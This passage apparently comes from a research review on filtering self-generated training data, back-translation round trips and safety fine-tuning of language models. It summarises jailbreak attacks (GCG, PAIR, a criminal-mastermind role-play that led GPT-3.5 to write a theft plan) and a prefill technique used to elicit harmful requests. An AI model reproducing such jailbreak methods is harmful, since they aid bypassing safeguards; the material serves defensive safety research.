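$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{m_2}{n_1} + m_1^2 + \frac{m_2^2 + m_1 m_3}{n_0}\right)$$

compared with $\sigma^2/n_0$ before it, where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the data. The term $m_1$ comes from the critic's bias, $m_2$ is the fraction of the variance that remains after filtering, and $m_3$ measures how lopsided the kept values are. Filtering reduces the random error in the estimate because $m_2$ is below 1, but it adds a bias that no amount of data removes.

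A slightly biased critic can improve a poor model but damage a good one. For example, a critic might keep values within one standard deviation of a centre that is wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 100 real values and unlimited generated ones, one round reduces the squared error from 0.010 to about 0.006 (in units of $\sigma^2$). With 1,000 real values, the same critic raises the error from 0.001 to about 0.005.

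A critic that keeps every value below 110, for example, has no centre. Each round removes only the highest values, and Yi and colleagues proved that the estimate then drifts downwards without limit. A guard model that rejects harmful responses but accepts every refusal is similarly one-sided. The comparison is loose, because responses do not lie along a single line, but it suggests that a safety filter also needs a way to reject overly cautious responses.

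### Images and summaries

Yi and colleagues tested these predictions on a small image generator first trained on 500 handwritten digits. Their critic, a network, estimated how likely each generated image was to be real, and they kept the top-scoring 10% for each digit. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). After 40 rounds with a critic trained on 60,000 real images, the generator scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Without filtering, the images deteriorated badly. With weaker critics, their quality plateaued early or declined.

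The critic was trained on 120 times as many real images as the generator, so its filtering could add a lot of information that the generator lacked. When the generator also started with all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved the FID.

Success also depended on the measure. In a related run of 50 rounds, the negative ELBO, which measures how well the generator accounts for real test images (lower is better), improved for roughly the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened. It ended at about 111, compared with 92.12 for a generator trained on all the real images. The critic rewarded images that looked real, and the generator kept getting better at producing them while getting worse at representing the full range of digits.

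For text, they fine-tuned SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, to summarise news articles. In each of 15 rounds, they kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human ones. The model's score rose and then levelled off, while without filtering it fluctuated around its starting point. Because this critic used the human summaries, the experiment shows that a well-informed filter can sustain improvement, but it provides little evidence about an unreliable one.

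*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) matches the predicted rise and fall more closely. Over five rounds of self-training without a filter, a language model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 45.5% to 41.4%. With a filter that checked only final answers, accuracy rose to 47.2% in the second round and then slipped to 46.2%. With a filter that also checked the reasoning, it reached 51.2% and was still rising. The reasoning filter was stricter, but it also selected for something different, so in Yi and colleagues' terms it probably moved the centre as well as narrowing the interval.

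### Losing variety

Repeated filtering can make a model's output less varied even if the critic never accepts a bad example. Suppose two equally good responses start out equally common, and the critic accepts one 95% of the time and the other 90%. After 20 rounds, the first is about three times as common as the second, and after 50 rounds it is about 15 times as common.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general version of this. In their model, a user or critic picks one of $K$ generated samples and tends to choose those with a higher reward $r(x)$. If $P_t(x)$ is the probability of generating sample $x$ in round $t$, then for large $K$

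$$P_{t+1}(x) = P_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{P_t}[e^{r}]}$$

The average reward climbs towards the highest level that the first model could reach, and everything with a lower reward disappears.

They demonstrated this with an image generator trained on ten kinds of object. In each round it produced 50,000 images, of which they kept 2,500. When they rewarded images that a classifier recognised as aeroplanes, almost all the images eventually showed aeroplanes. When they then rewarded the classifier's confidence, whichever object it recognised, the shares of the ten objects still grew more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some objects than others.

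Adding real images in every round, with two-thirds of the training weight, kept the shares roughly equal while the reward still rose. The proof that the model stays close to the real data requires the synthetic fraction to be below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of samples the critic picks from. If it picks the best of four, less than a quarter of the training data can be synthetic. Most self-generated safety datasets have a much larger synthetic fraction.

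*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) also found that a limited amount of real data gives less protection if someone manipulates the selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds that human preferences can shift in response to the model's output. A safety critic could shift in a similar way if developers retrained it on responses it had already filtered.

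### Where language models break the assumptions

The breakdown point is not a safe limit on the number of errors in a language model's training data. Feng and colleagues assume that the critic judges each example independently, but a guard model that misses one harmful response will probably miss others of the same kind. Consistent mistakes can also do serious damage long before they are a majority, as the untranslated copies did in Khayrallah and Koehn's translation experiment.

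Yi and colleagues' theory allows for systematic errors, but it measures bias as the distance from one correct set of parameters. They acknowledge that there may be no single correct model of language. Two good responses to the same prompt can differ completely, and a critic can be biased about politics but accurate about fraud. Some parts of a model's behaviour could therefore move towards the truth while others move away from it.

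The theories also describe a new model that learns only from the data it receives, while safety fine-tuning usually continues training the model that wrote the data. Feng and colleagues compared the two in the eigenvalue task, this time counting answers within 2% of the truth as correct. They used a million of the generator's answers, each the best of 50 candidates. A new model trained on these answers reached 84.0% accuracy. The generator rose from 66% to 74.1%, while a different model that started at 62% reached 82.6%. With the best of five candidates, the generator fell slightly to 64.9%, and the other model rose to 70.8%. In this task at least, the generator learned less from its own best answers than a similar model did.

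## Can a round trip be applied to prompts and safety responses?

A developer can check a translation by translating it back and comparing the result with the original. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot's response is to infer the prompt from the response and compare it with the real prompt. Language models can infer prompts well enough for researchers to build training data with them, but those researchers wanted helpful answers. A good refusal may reveal very little about the prompt, so a round-trip score can favour harmful responses over safe ones.

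### Writing instructions for existing text

In 2023, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, treated passages from web pages as answers and had a model write the instruction that each passage would answer. They named the resulting model Humpback. The procedure works as follows:

1. Take 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, and fine-tune LLaMA, an open language model from Meta, to produce the instruction from the answer.
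2. Use this backward model to write instructions for 502,133 web passages.
3. Fine-tune another copy of LLaMA on the same 3,200 pairs in the normal direction, and have it rate each new pair from 1 to 5.
4. Fine-tune LLaMA on the original pairs and the best new ones.
5. Have the improved model rate all the new pairs again, and repeat step 4.

As in back-translation, the output side of each pair is human text. The critic is a rating prompt. No model regenerates the passage from the instruction, so the check isn't a round trip. Only a perfect answer from an AI assistant gets a 5. A helpful answer that reads like a blog post gets a 3, and one that is incomplete, off-topic or "controversial" gets a 1.

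After the second rating, 195,043 pairs (39%) scored at least 4, and 41,821 (8%) scored at least 4.5. The 7-billion-parameter model kept improving as filtered pairs were added, but it did not improve with more unfiltered pairs. Filtering was needed even though people had written the outputs, because a fluent web passage can still be a bad answer to any prompt, whereas in translation almost any well-written sentence is a reasonable target.

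The critic made many mistakes. Li and colleagues tested it on 250 pairs that one of them had labelled, and 20% of the pairs were good. The table uses the symbols from the theory of imperfect critics, and we calculated the values of $\psi$ from the published figures.

| Critic | Good pairs accepted ($\phi$) | Bad pairs accepted ($\psi$) | Share of accepted pairs that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of the model | 9% | 3% | 44% |
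| Second version | 44% | 10% | 52% |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 92% | 3% | 88% |

More than half of the pairs the first critic accepted were bad. The second critic accepted four times as many pairs, and they were slightly better, so retraining improved its selection as well as loosening its threshold. When the researchers trained a model on 100 pairs from each critic, GPT-4's selection gave the best results. The difference between the first two critics' results was within the margin of error.

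None of these methods was designed for safety. The researchers tested Humpback on 30 sensitive prompts and found it mostly cautious, but that is too few prompts to prove much. The rating scale would probably penalize refusals, since it gives the lowest score to an answer that is "not exactly what the user asked for".

### Rewriting and reconstruction

*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) added a step that rewrites the response, whereas a filter can only keep or drop a pair. The researchers generated instructions for web documents much as Humpback's developers had, then asked Llama-2-70B-chat to write a better response based on each instruction and its document. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

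| Win rate after training on | 7-billion-parameter model, 12,800 pairs | 70-billion-parameter model, 51,200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pairs | 71.70% | 87.42% |
| Rewritten pairs, without a filter | 73.44% | 90.52% |
| Filtered, then rewritten pairs | 74.38% | 91.74% |

Rewriting helped more than filtering, and doing both worked best. The training sets within each column were the same size, so filtering didn't score lower because it discarded data. The gain from rewriting also didn't come only from the rewriting model's own knowledge. With 25,600 instructions, training on rewritten documents gave a win rate of 90.22%, compared with 87.58% for answers that the same model wrote without seeing the documents.

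Rewriting could be useful for safety data too, because a developer could turn a curt refusal into a helpful one instead of discarding it. But the rewriter may introduce faults that a critic has to catch.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle-Instruct*, came closer to a true round trip. They used no paired examples at all. They counted any paragraph with a question mark as a question and any other paragraph as an answer, had a model tidy up both, and then ran this loop:

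1. A forward model writes answers to the questions.
2. A backward model trains to recover the original questions from those answers.
3. The backward model writes questions for the answer paragraphs.
4. The forward model trains to recover the original paragraphs from those questions.

This is iterative back-translation with questions and answers in place of two languages. After the last cycle, an optional filter runs the machine-written half of each pair through the opposite model and compares the result with the original half, using numerical representations of their meaning. The filter sorts the texts into 200 groups by content and drops the worst 5% of each, so that it doesn't delete whole topics.

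Most of the improvement came from the loop rather than the filter. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 47.13 on four tests of knowledge and reasoning before training. Training on one dataset raised the average to 53.24 without the filter and 54.17 with it, and training on another raised it to 51.07 without the filter and 51.00 with it. The filter kept 95% of the data, so we can't conclude much about strict round-trip filtering. The tests also measured whether the model could answer questions, not whether it refused when it should.

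### One harmful request, four responses

In this invented example, a user writes, "Write an email that tricks my neighbour into revealing her bank password." The table shows four possible responses and what a backward model might guess from each.

| Response | Likely guess at the request |
|---|---|
| **Compliance:** a convincing email that claims to come from the neighbour's bank | "Write an email from a bank asking a customer to confirm her password" |
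| **Bare refusal:** "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | Any harmful request |
| **Explained refusal:** "I can't help you trick your neighbour out of her bank password, because she could lose her savings. I can write her a warning about emails like this." | "Help me trick my neighbour into giving me her bank password" |
| **Irrelevant reply:** a recipe for leek soup | "How do I make leek soup?" |

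Of the three responses that address the request, compliance makes it easiest to recover, because the email has to contain most of what the user asked for. The bare refusal makes it hardest. Bayes' rule gives the reason. The probability that response $y$ came from prompt $x$ is

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{\sum_{x'} p(y \mid x')\,p(x')}$$

If a model gives the same refusal to every harmful prompt, $p(y \mid x)$ is the same for all of them. A backward model can then infer from the refusal that the prompt was harmful, but not which harmful prompt it was. With 1,000 equally common harmful prompts, even a perfect backward model would guess correctly once in 1,000 attempts on average.

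A translation should preserve the original's content, so the round trip correctly rejected the Russian for "yes" as a translation of "I can sing". But a refusal can be a good response even if it preserves none of the prompt's content.

A guard model has different weaknesses. It should reject the email, but it may accept all the other responses, including the soup recipe, because none of them is dangerous. To see how the two critics combine, suppose a model writes 1,000 responses to harmful prompts and the critics make their mistakes independently. In this example, with invented rates, the round trip accepts 90% of compliant responses, 2% of bare refusals, 70% of explained refusals and no irrelevant replies. The guard accepts 10% of compliant responses and all the other responses.

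| | Written | Kept by the round trip | Kept by the guard | Kept by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 200 | 180 | 20 | 18 |
| Bare refusals | 500 | 10 | 500 | 10 |
| Explained refusals | 200 | 140 | 200 | 140 |
| Irrelevant replies | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 330 | 820 | 168 |
| Harmful share | 20% | 55% | 2.4% | 10.7% |

Used alone, the round trip raises the harmful share of the data from 20% to 55%. As a safety critic, it accepts 90% of bad examples ($\psi = 0.90$) but only 19% of good ones ($\phi = 0.19$). Raising its threshold would probably increase the harmful share further, because compliant responses score highest.

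Using both critics removes the irrelevant replies and raises the share of explained refusals from 24% of the guard's selection to 83% of the joint selection. But the harmful share is more than four times as high as with the guard alone, because the round trip removes mostly safe responses and keeps nearly all the harmful ones that the guard missed. To bring the harmful share back to the guard-only level of 2.4%, the guard would have to accept only about 2% of compliant responses instead of 10%. A safety critic is therefore essential, and adding a round trip to it can still increase the share of harmful responses. A critic that reads the prompt and response together could reject the soup recipe without favoring compliant responses.

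The round trip is more promising for harmless prompts. If someone asks for a leek soup recipe, a model can reconstruct the request from the recipe but not from a refusal, so a round trip would catch over-refusals as well as irrelevant replies. Lee and colleagues' pipeline already handles harmful and harmless prompts separately, so a developer could use the round trip on the harmless ones only. We know of no experiment that has tried this.

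### Recovering only part of the prompt

Like a refusal, the answer to a math problem can reveal too little about the input. If a box contains three red balls and five blue ones, the total is 8, but 8 is also the answer to 10 − 2 and countless other questions. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why round trips fail for mathematics, and proposes a partial remedy.

They split the input $x$ into a known part $x_k$ and a hidden part $x_u$. The model answers the full question. It then sees only its answer $y$ and the known part, and tries to work out the hidden part. If $\hat{x}_u$ is its attempt, the reward is

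$$r(x, y) \propto \exp\big(-\lambda\, d(x_u, \hat{x}_u)\big)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between the hidden part and the attempt, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the reward falls as that difference grows. In the example, the model would see the answer 8 and the three red balls, and would have to work out that there were five blue ones.

Some numbers are not useful to hide, so she and her colleagues sample several answers to each question and keep a hidden number only if exactly one of those answers lets the model recover it. In one of their examples, a geometry problem with three candidate answers, the model recovered a hidden length in 69.1% of attempts from the correct answer and never from the two wrong ones.

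Training with this reward raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 67.9% to 74.4% on four sets of competition problems. Without the selection rule, its average on three of the sets was 5.4 points lower. In a separate experiment, the reward worked about as well as one based on the correct answers.

The remedy is hard to apply to our harmful request. Suppose a developer hides the words "bank password". A model could recover them from the compliant email or the explained refusal, but still not from the bare refusal. It might also guess them from the rest of the prompt, but then even the soup recipe would pass. The selection rule would also discard this prompt, because the model can recover the hidden words from two different responses. That rule suits a mathematics problem with one right answer, but a harmful prompt has many acceptable responses.

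She and her colleagues say open-ended tasks remain difficult for their method. For creative writing, they suggest hiding a requirement such as the theme or tone, but they have not tested this. A safety developer might similarly hide whether the prompt was harmful. Both refusals would reveal that the prompt was harmful, but the fraudulent email would too.

### Using the inferred prompt against jailbreaks

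Because compliance reveals the request so clearly, a developer can use the recovered request as evidence against the response. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, built a defence on this idea. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model comply with something it would normally refuse. The defence runs while the model is in use, and does not involve training:

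1. Have the model respond to the user's prompt. If it refuses, return a standard refusal.
2. Otherwise, show only the response to a second model and ask it to guess the request. If several requests fit, it should give the most harmful.
3. Calculate how probable the original response would be if the guess were the prompt. If the probability is too low, the guess is unreliable, so return the original response.
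4. Otherwise, give the guessed request to the first model. If it refuses, return the standard refusal. If it complies, return the original response.

The jailbreak in one test was an instruction to play a criminal mastermind and begin the reply with set wording. GPT-3.5 complied and wrote a plan for a theft. The second model inferred the request "Steal from a high-value target" from that plan, and GPT-3.5 refused the inferred request.

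The researchers tested the defence on 50 harmful requests. Without it, Vicuna-13B, a chatbot with little safety training, withstood only 8% of the attacks by each of two automated methods, GCG and PAIR. The defence raised this to 98% for GCG and 94% for PAIR. When PAIR could try out its prompts on the defended system, the PAIR figure fell to 56%. The definition of success was generous, since GPT-4 rated each response for harm from 1 to 10 and any rating below 10 counted as a successful defence.

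Wang and colleagues also had Vicuna rate how harmful its own responses were, which stopped only 30% of the GCG attacks. They say this method needed more careful prompting to work properly on Vicuna, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, a model may be better at refusing a plainly worded request than at judging a response.

Step 3 is meant to limit over-refusal, because a wrong guess can make the model refuse a harmless prompt. It is also a kind of round trip, from the response to a prompt and back. The table shows its effect on Vicuna, with answer quality on harmless prompts rated from 1 to 10.

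| | PAIR attacks withstood | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8% | 6.80 |
| Defence without step 3 | 94% | 6.11 |
| Defence with the threshold used in the main tests | 94% | 6.34 |
| Defence with a stricter threshold | 90% | 6.40 |

The same procedure could serve as a critic for self-generated safety data. Like the guard in our example, it would reject the fraudulent email and keep the other three responses, so it would not filter out irrelevant replies. It also works only if the model already refuses plainly worded harmful requests, and a model that needs safety training may not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that the second model may be unable to read a response written in code.

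The defence has since become a baseline for newer methods. *Prefix Probing* (2025) adapts it to detect harmful content, and *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) runs it with a single model in both roles. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreak defences more broadly in *PandaGuard*, using 49 models, and found that defences as a group cut the success of attacks by a third to a half. Stronger defences tended to reduce the quality of ordinary answers more, by up to 25%.

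Later work also casts doubt on the defence's way of recognising refusals, which is to search for typical phrases. In *PandaGuard*, a judge that worked this way had an agreement of only 0.07 to 0.13 with language-model judges, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored attacks written in languages with little training data. The success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a language model as judge. A response without a stock refusal phrase is evidently not always harmful. The jailbreak defence could mistake an unusually worded refusal in step 4 for compliance and give the user the harmful response.

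### Safety data in other languages

Round trips have a more literal use in safety when developers translate English safety data into other languages. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, did this at NVIDIA to train a guard model in nine languages. Their pipeline has four stages:

1. Separate the examples that depend on a particular culture from those that apply anywhere.
2. Have a language model adapt the cultural examples to each new culture, still in English. Four other models then vote on whether each adapted text is safe, and it stays only if the majority agrees with the original label.
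3. Translate everything with Google Translate.
4. Translate each text back into English, and keep it only if its safety label matches the label of the English text it came from.

An English guard model supplies the labels in the last stage. A second critic, a language model, scores each translation for accuracy, fluency and similar qualities. Its threshold is a low 3.5 out of 5, so it removes few examples.

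The researchers compare a safety label, not the wording or the full meaning. Harmful texts that stay harmful and refusals that stay safe both pass, so the round trip does not favour compliance here. The researchers accept small changes in meaning because they consider a changed label the worse error. For example, a question about stealing a car would pass if it came back as one about stealing a bicycle.

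The check can also catch refusals to translate, a problem specific to safety data. Language models sometimes refuse to translate harmful text, which is partly why Joshi and colleagues chose Google Translate. If a refusal replaced the translation of an unsafe text, the back-translation would also be a refusal, and the change from unsafe to safe would reveal the error.

The filter has the usual weaknesses of a round trip, and it also depends on the English guard. If the guard can't detect a type of harm, it may label both versions safe even when the translation has changed the meaning.

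Adding quality filtering raised the guard's average F1 score on eight tests from 83.12 to 84.17. F1 combines how many harmful texts a guard catches with how often the texts it flags are harmful. About half of the gain came from one test, and three of the eight scores fell slightly. The round trip's contribution is unclear because the comparison doesn't separate the label check from the translation scores, and the paper describes the earlier versions as filtered too.

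Even a clear gain for a guard would not show that the method works for training a chatbot. A guard only takes the translated text as input, while a chatbot would learn to write the translated responses, including any clumsy or garbled refusal still labeled "safe".

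## What has filtering self-generated safety data achieved in experiments?

We know of no experiment that has applied a round-trip filter to self-generated safety data. The closest experiments are outside safety. *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) describes a filter for question-answer pairs that GPT-4 wrote about a passage. GPT-4 answers each question again without seeing the original answer, and the filter keeps the pair only if the two answers match. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023), a model produces an answer and also judges it, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the cases where the two agree. The safety experiments filter with guard models or language-model judges instead, so they provide evidence about critics but not about whether a round trip would add anything.

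### A model trained on its own refusals

ThinkSafe, the method of Lee and colleagues, is the fullest test so far. Each model writes one response per prompt, with an instruction to refuse added to the harmful prompts, and is then trained for three epochs on the responses that Llama-Guard-3 accepts.

The table covers four Qwen3 models and three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained to reason. Harm is our average of the share of harmful responses on three benchmarks, over-refusal is the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model refused, and reasoning is average accuracy on four benchmarks.

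| Model | Responses to harmful prompts discarded | Harm, before → after | Over-refusal, before → after | Reasoning, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.84% | 62.6% → 37.4% | 5.2% → 6.4% | 45.0% → 44.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.29% | 46.6% → 22.5% | 1.2% → 2.0% | 64.9% → 64.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.35% | 29.8% → 5.8% | 0.8% → 2.8% | 74.5% → 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.16% | 26.0% → 5.6% | 0.4% → 1.2% | 76.1% → 78.4% |
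| R1-Distill-1.5B | 12.86% | 67.0% → 55.9% | 0.0% → 1.2% | 53.8% → 57.3% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 2.93% | 57.9% → 39.2% | 1.2% → 0.4% | 69.2% → 69.6% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 0.48% | 52.0% → 24.9% | 0.4% → 1.6% | 67.7% → 67.6% |

Harm fell in every model, and reasoning scores never dropped by more than a point. Two larger Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, followed the same pattern. Lee and colleagues say that over-refusal often ended up below the original model's level, but in their figures this happened in only one of the nine models. In the other eight it rose, by at most seven of the 250 prompts.

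The models that had the fewest responses discarded also tended to improve the most, presumably because a model that reliably refuses when instructed also writes better refusals to train on. The guard discarded an eighth of R1-Distill-1.5B's responses, and after training the model still gave harmful answers to more than half of the harmful prompts.

### How much of this was the filter?

For the larger models, the Llama-Guard-3 filter removed almost nothing. By our calculation, it removed about 30 of Qwen3-8B's responses to nearly 18,000 harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues report no run without the filter, but two of their other experiments suggest that it mattered little. In one, replacing Llama-Guard-3 with WildGuard changed the overall safety score by less than a point for all seven models in the table.

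The other experiment compared ThinkSafe with methods that generate new responses throughout training. One was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which Qwen3-0.6B wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the reward for each response rose with the guard's confidence that it was safe. Another was on-policy self-distillation, in which the model in training writes a response and a frozen copy of the original model, prompted with the instruction to refuse, supplies target probabilities for each next token. The safety average combines the three harm rates with the over-refusal rate, so lower is better.

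| Qwen3-0.6B | Safety average | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with an added penalty | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

(The penalty keeps the model's token probabilities on harmless prompts close to the original model's.)

ThinkSafe was safer than GRPO and took about a seventh of the time. But self-distillation, which used the refusal instruction without a guard, did about as well as ThinkSafe. GRPO, which used the guard without the instruction, did clearly worse. This suggests the instruction was the main cause of the improvement, though the comparison covers only the smallest model and the methods differ in other ways.

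The harm scores also have a weakness, because Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the training data and judged the answers on all three harm benchmarks. If it fails to detect some kind of harm, responses with that harm stay in the training data and similar answers count as safe in the test. The run that used WildGuard as the filter doesn't resolve this, because Llama-Guard-3 still scored the answers. An independent judge would have been a better check, particularly as guard models can disagree widely about the same model's answers.

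### The smallest change that passes the guard

Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using the model's own responses. Let $p$ be the original model's distribution of responses to a prompt, and let $\alpha$ be the chance that the guard accepts one. Remove all the responses that the guard rejects, scale up the rest so that their probabilities add to 1, and call the result $p^+$. For any other distribution $r$ that contains only accepted responses,

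$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^+)$$

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are the same. The first term on the right doesn't depend on $r$, and the second is zero only when $r = p^+$. So of all the distributions that always satisfy the guard, the distribution of the model's own accepted responses is the closest to the original model.

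Suppose a model complies with a request 70% of the time, gives one refusal 20% of the time and gives another refusal 10% of the time. The guard accepts only the refusals, so $\alpha = 0.3$, and $p^+$ gives the first refusal a probability of two-thirds and the second one-third. The divergence of $p^+$ from the original model is $-\log 0.3$, or 1.20. A teacher that used the two refusals equally often would have a divergence of 1.26.

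The lemma applies to responses the guard accepts, which aren't necessarily safe. If the guard misses a harmful response, $p^+$ includes it and gives it a higher probability than the original model does. The lemma also doesn't fully describe ThinkSafe, because the instruction to refuse can change which refusals the model prefers. Lee and colleagues prove that if this distortion is small enough, their data still stays closer to the original model than a teacher's data does, but they don't measure the distortion directly.

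ThinkSafe measured how predictable each method's data was to the model before training. On Qwen3-1.7B, the perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a model) was 1.55 for ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 for data from a teacher model. ThinkSafe also trained Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B on each other's responses. Both got worse at reasoning, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 percentage points. Qwen3-1.7B was the better reasoner before training, so some of its loss may come from copying a weaker model, but that can't explain why R1-Distill-1.5B also got worse.

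### Five passes out of five

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a much stricter filter in *SafeChain*, and it did worse. They had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write five responses to each of 50,000 prompts. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard labelled all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random for training.

This is the rule, mentioned earlier, that keeps a prompt with probability $\alpha^5$. The table compares it with two looser ones.

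| Chance that one response passes ($\alpha$) | Sample one, keep it if it passes | Sample five, require all to pass | Sample five, require at least one to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 59% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 17% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.2% | 83% |

If a developer starts with equal numbers of prompts whose responses pass the guard 90% and 30% of the time, requiring all five responses to pass leaves a dataset in which 99.6% of the prompts are the easy kind. If the samples are independent, a response picked from five that all passed is exactly as likely to be harmful as a single passing response to the same prompt, so the stricter rule only changes which prompts remain. Requiring just one pass keeps most of the hard prompts, but also more of the guard's mistakes.

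Real prompts vary widely in difficulty. When Jiang and colleagues tested the same 70-billion-parameter model on 50 jailbreak prompts, 71.6% of its responses were safe. If every prompt had been equally hard, all five responses would have been safe for 19% of them. The actual figure was 52%, so the failures were concentrated in the other 48% of prompts, all of which the all-five rule would discard.

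In the SafeChain data, 69% of the plain harmful prompts and 74% of the harmful jailbreak prompts survived, compared with 88% of the harmless ones. (The two harmless categories have exactly 11,056 prompts each, so the researchers probably trimmed them to reach a round total of 40,000.)

Lee and colleagues tested the all-five rule on self-generated data, without the instruction to refuse. On Qwen3-8B, it gave a safety average of 21.3%, slightly worse than the 19.6% before training, while ThinkSafe reached 4.5%. The selection effect may explain this, because the accepted responses to the surviving prompts barely differ from what the model would have written anyway. The lemma gives a divergence of 0.11 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 1.20 at $\alpha = 0.3$.

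The two runs also differed in the refusal instruction, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of strictness. With the instruction, 99.84% of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful prompts passed the guard, so even the all-five rule would have kept at least 99.2% of the prompts. The rule therefore discards many prompts only when the generator's responses often fail the guard. Lee and colleagues don't report a run without the instruction that filters single responses, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

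ThinkSafe's prompts also came from the SafeChain dataset. They had already passed the all-five rule with the larger model's responses, so ThinkSafe never used the 7,112 harmful prompts that the rule had removed. This may partly explain its low discard rates. Its success also suggests that losing prompts that are hard for another model does less damage than losing prompts that are hard for the model being trained.

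### When safe-looking data doesn't teach safety

Missing prompts can't be the main reason that SafeChain itself had a weak effect. Jiang and colleagues made a second dataset with the same 40,000 prompts and safe responses by GPT-3.5, and trained the same models on each. These are the results for R1-Distill-7B:

| | Before training | SafeChain responses | GPT-3.5 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests (StrongReject) | 36.4% | 53.4% | 95.2% |
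| Safe responses to jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 49.6% | 61.2% | 96.8% |
| Programming problems solved (LiveCodeBench) | 39.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% |

The prompts that survived filtering were evidently enough to teach the model to refuse when paired with suitable responses. But GPT-3.5's responses contain no long reasoning, and training on them ruined the model's programming ability. Jiang and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal, so some of the model's apparent safety may have come from refusing harmless requests as well.

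Training on SafeChain's data made some fairly safe models less safe. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses on StrongReject from 4.5% to 39.0%. Llama Guard had classified every response in that dataset as safe, yet a Llama Guard model classified many of the trained model's answers as unsafe. Training on responses that are acceptable by themselves can still make a model respond harmfully to other prompts.

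One explanation, from *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), is that models trained on SafeChain reason about how to solve a request whether or not it is harmful. That would also explain why they rarely refuse harmless prompts. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) likewise found that models refused fewer harmless requests after SafeChain training but had limited protection against harmful ones.

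*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the same problem as SafeChain. It trained R1-Distill-7B on responses from the full DeepSeek-R1 that a different guard had labelled safe. The success rate of PAIR jailbreaks fell only from 66% to 54%, and the approved training data contained five risky patterns of reasoning.

### Rewriting failures instead of dropping them

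In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) kept the prompts on which the model failed, which a filter would discard, and replaced the responses. They wanted to stop ordinary fine-tuning from weakening a model's safety training, which can happen even when the new data is harmless. For example, after 7,000 steps of training on school mathematics, Llama 3's rate of harmful responses to jailbreak prompts rose from 10.5% to 22.9%.

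Their method makes the model write both the prompts and the responses:

1. Tell the model that it refused a specific request over, say, privacy concerns, and ask it to repeat the request. Begin its reply with "Sure, the specific request is" and let it continue. Do this 512 times for each of 38 topics.
2. Remove prompts that are trivial, garbled, off-topic or nearly identical to others.
3. Have the model answer the remaining prompts, and label the answers with WildGuard.
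4. Where an answer is unsafe, show the model the prompt again with a note that it is harmful, and use the resulting refusal instead.
5. Mix the safety data with the ordinary training data in a ratio of one to nine. Draw half of the safety examples from the rewritten cases if there are enough of them.

The researchers tried each stage on two models and averaged the share of harmful responses over five training tasks and four safety tests.

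| Safety data added during fine-tuning | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% |
| All generated data | 0.55% | 5.91% |
| After removing bad prompts | 0.57% | 5.99% |
| Then dropping unsafe responses | 0.55% | 4.99% |
| Then rewriting unsafe responses instead | 0.50% | 0.58% |

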